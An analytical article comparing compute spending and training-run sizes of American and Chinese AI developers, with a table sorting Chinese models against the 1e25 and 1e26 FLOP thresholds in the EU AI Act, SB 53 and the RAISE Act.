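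SemiAnalysis estimated that the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China drew more than 1.5 gigawatts in total, while OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. China's total capacity is larger because it also has legally imported Nvidia chips and its own Ascend and Kunlun chips, but many companies share it.

A company with fewer chips can narrow the gap between its training runs and a larger rival's by devoting more of its fleet to one model. At 30% utilisation, DeepSeek's 20,000 chips would need 19 days for V4-Pro's pretraining, whereas Anthropic could complete a run ten times as large in about three days using its whole fleet. The larger fleet lets Anthropic run more experiments and serve more users while a model trains. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between R&D and serving users.

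### The gap in yearly spending

The published figures support Epoch AI's finding that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. According to their prospectuses, MiniMax and Zhipu together spent $357 million on research compute over slightly different one-year periods. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's, which would be about $6.5 billion, or 18 times the Chinese total. Anthropic's bill includes computing for its users, while the Chinese total covers only research. If half of Anthropic's spending went to research, as at OpenAI, the ratio would be about nine.

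Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023, more than the combined research spending that MiniMax and Zhipu reported in their prospectuses. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts its bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than the $7.4 billion that DeepSeek raised in its first outside funding round.

Those three start-ups are not representative of China as a whole. Alibaba and Tencent together invested $18 billion in AI in a single quarter. That is comparable to what the largest American developers spend on computing, although only part of the $18 billion pays for developing models.

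A lab's compute budget is a poor guide to the size of its training runs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. A run of 6.6e25 FLOP would cost about $106 million at 35% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour. OpenAI therefore probably did more research for GPT-5.

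A company with a bigger research budget can also get more out of its final training runs, because it can test more ideas first. Chinese developers close part of this gap by copying published methods and training on the output of American models. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to another model. It guesses that training on other models' output lets a company come close to frontier capabilities with several times less compute, but doubts that this makes up for a tenfold disadvantage.

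### Which models the legal thresholds would cover

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 1e25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their threshold for frontier models at 1e26 FLOP, according to 机器之心. Anthropic supported SB 53 and called 1e26 a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed a threshold of 1e25 for models from large developers, IT之家 reports.

No Chinese model in the table reaches 1e26 FLOP. At 1e25, the threshold would divide the Chinese models as follows:

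| Position relative to 1e25 FLOP | Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Above, on the available figures | Pangu Ultra, Qwen3.8-Max |
| Probably above | Kimi K3, Qwen4-Max |
| Too close to call | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, LongCat-2.0, Qwen3-Max |
| Below | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B-A22B, GLM-4.5, GLM-5, MiniMax-M2 |

V4-Pro's pretraining comes to 9.7e24 FLOP by the simple rule, about 3% short of the 1e25 threshold. The attention compute that the rule omits or DeepSeek's elaborate post-training could make up the difference, and V4-Pro is more likely above the threshold than below it if the law counts both. K3 would pass 1e25 FLOP with 16 trillion training tokens, Qwen3.8-Max with 17.5 trillion and Qwen4-Max with 23.5 trillion. Moonshot and Alibaba have not disclosed how many tokens they used, so a regulator would need to get the counts from them.

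Epoch AI counts variants of the same base model as one model, and it expected the EU to do the same unless the changes significantly modify the model's risk. If Moonshot made K3.1-Pro by training K3 further, the two could therefore count as one model above the threshold.

McCandlish argued that a threshold of 1e26 FLOP alone can miss capable models, because algorithms improve while the number stays fixed. backslashN concluded more broadly from the disclosure that international agreements based on monitoring large clusters may soon fail to catch dangerous training runs. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require, and that models with those capabilities may still need more than 1e26 FLOP.

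A threshold of 1e26 FLOP would currently affect almost no Chinese models. The only reported project that comes close is ByteDance's model with up to 10 trillion parameters, which would take 9.6e25 FLOP at the top of the range estimated earlier. Reinforcement learning could bring its total above 1e26.
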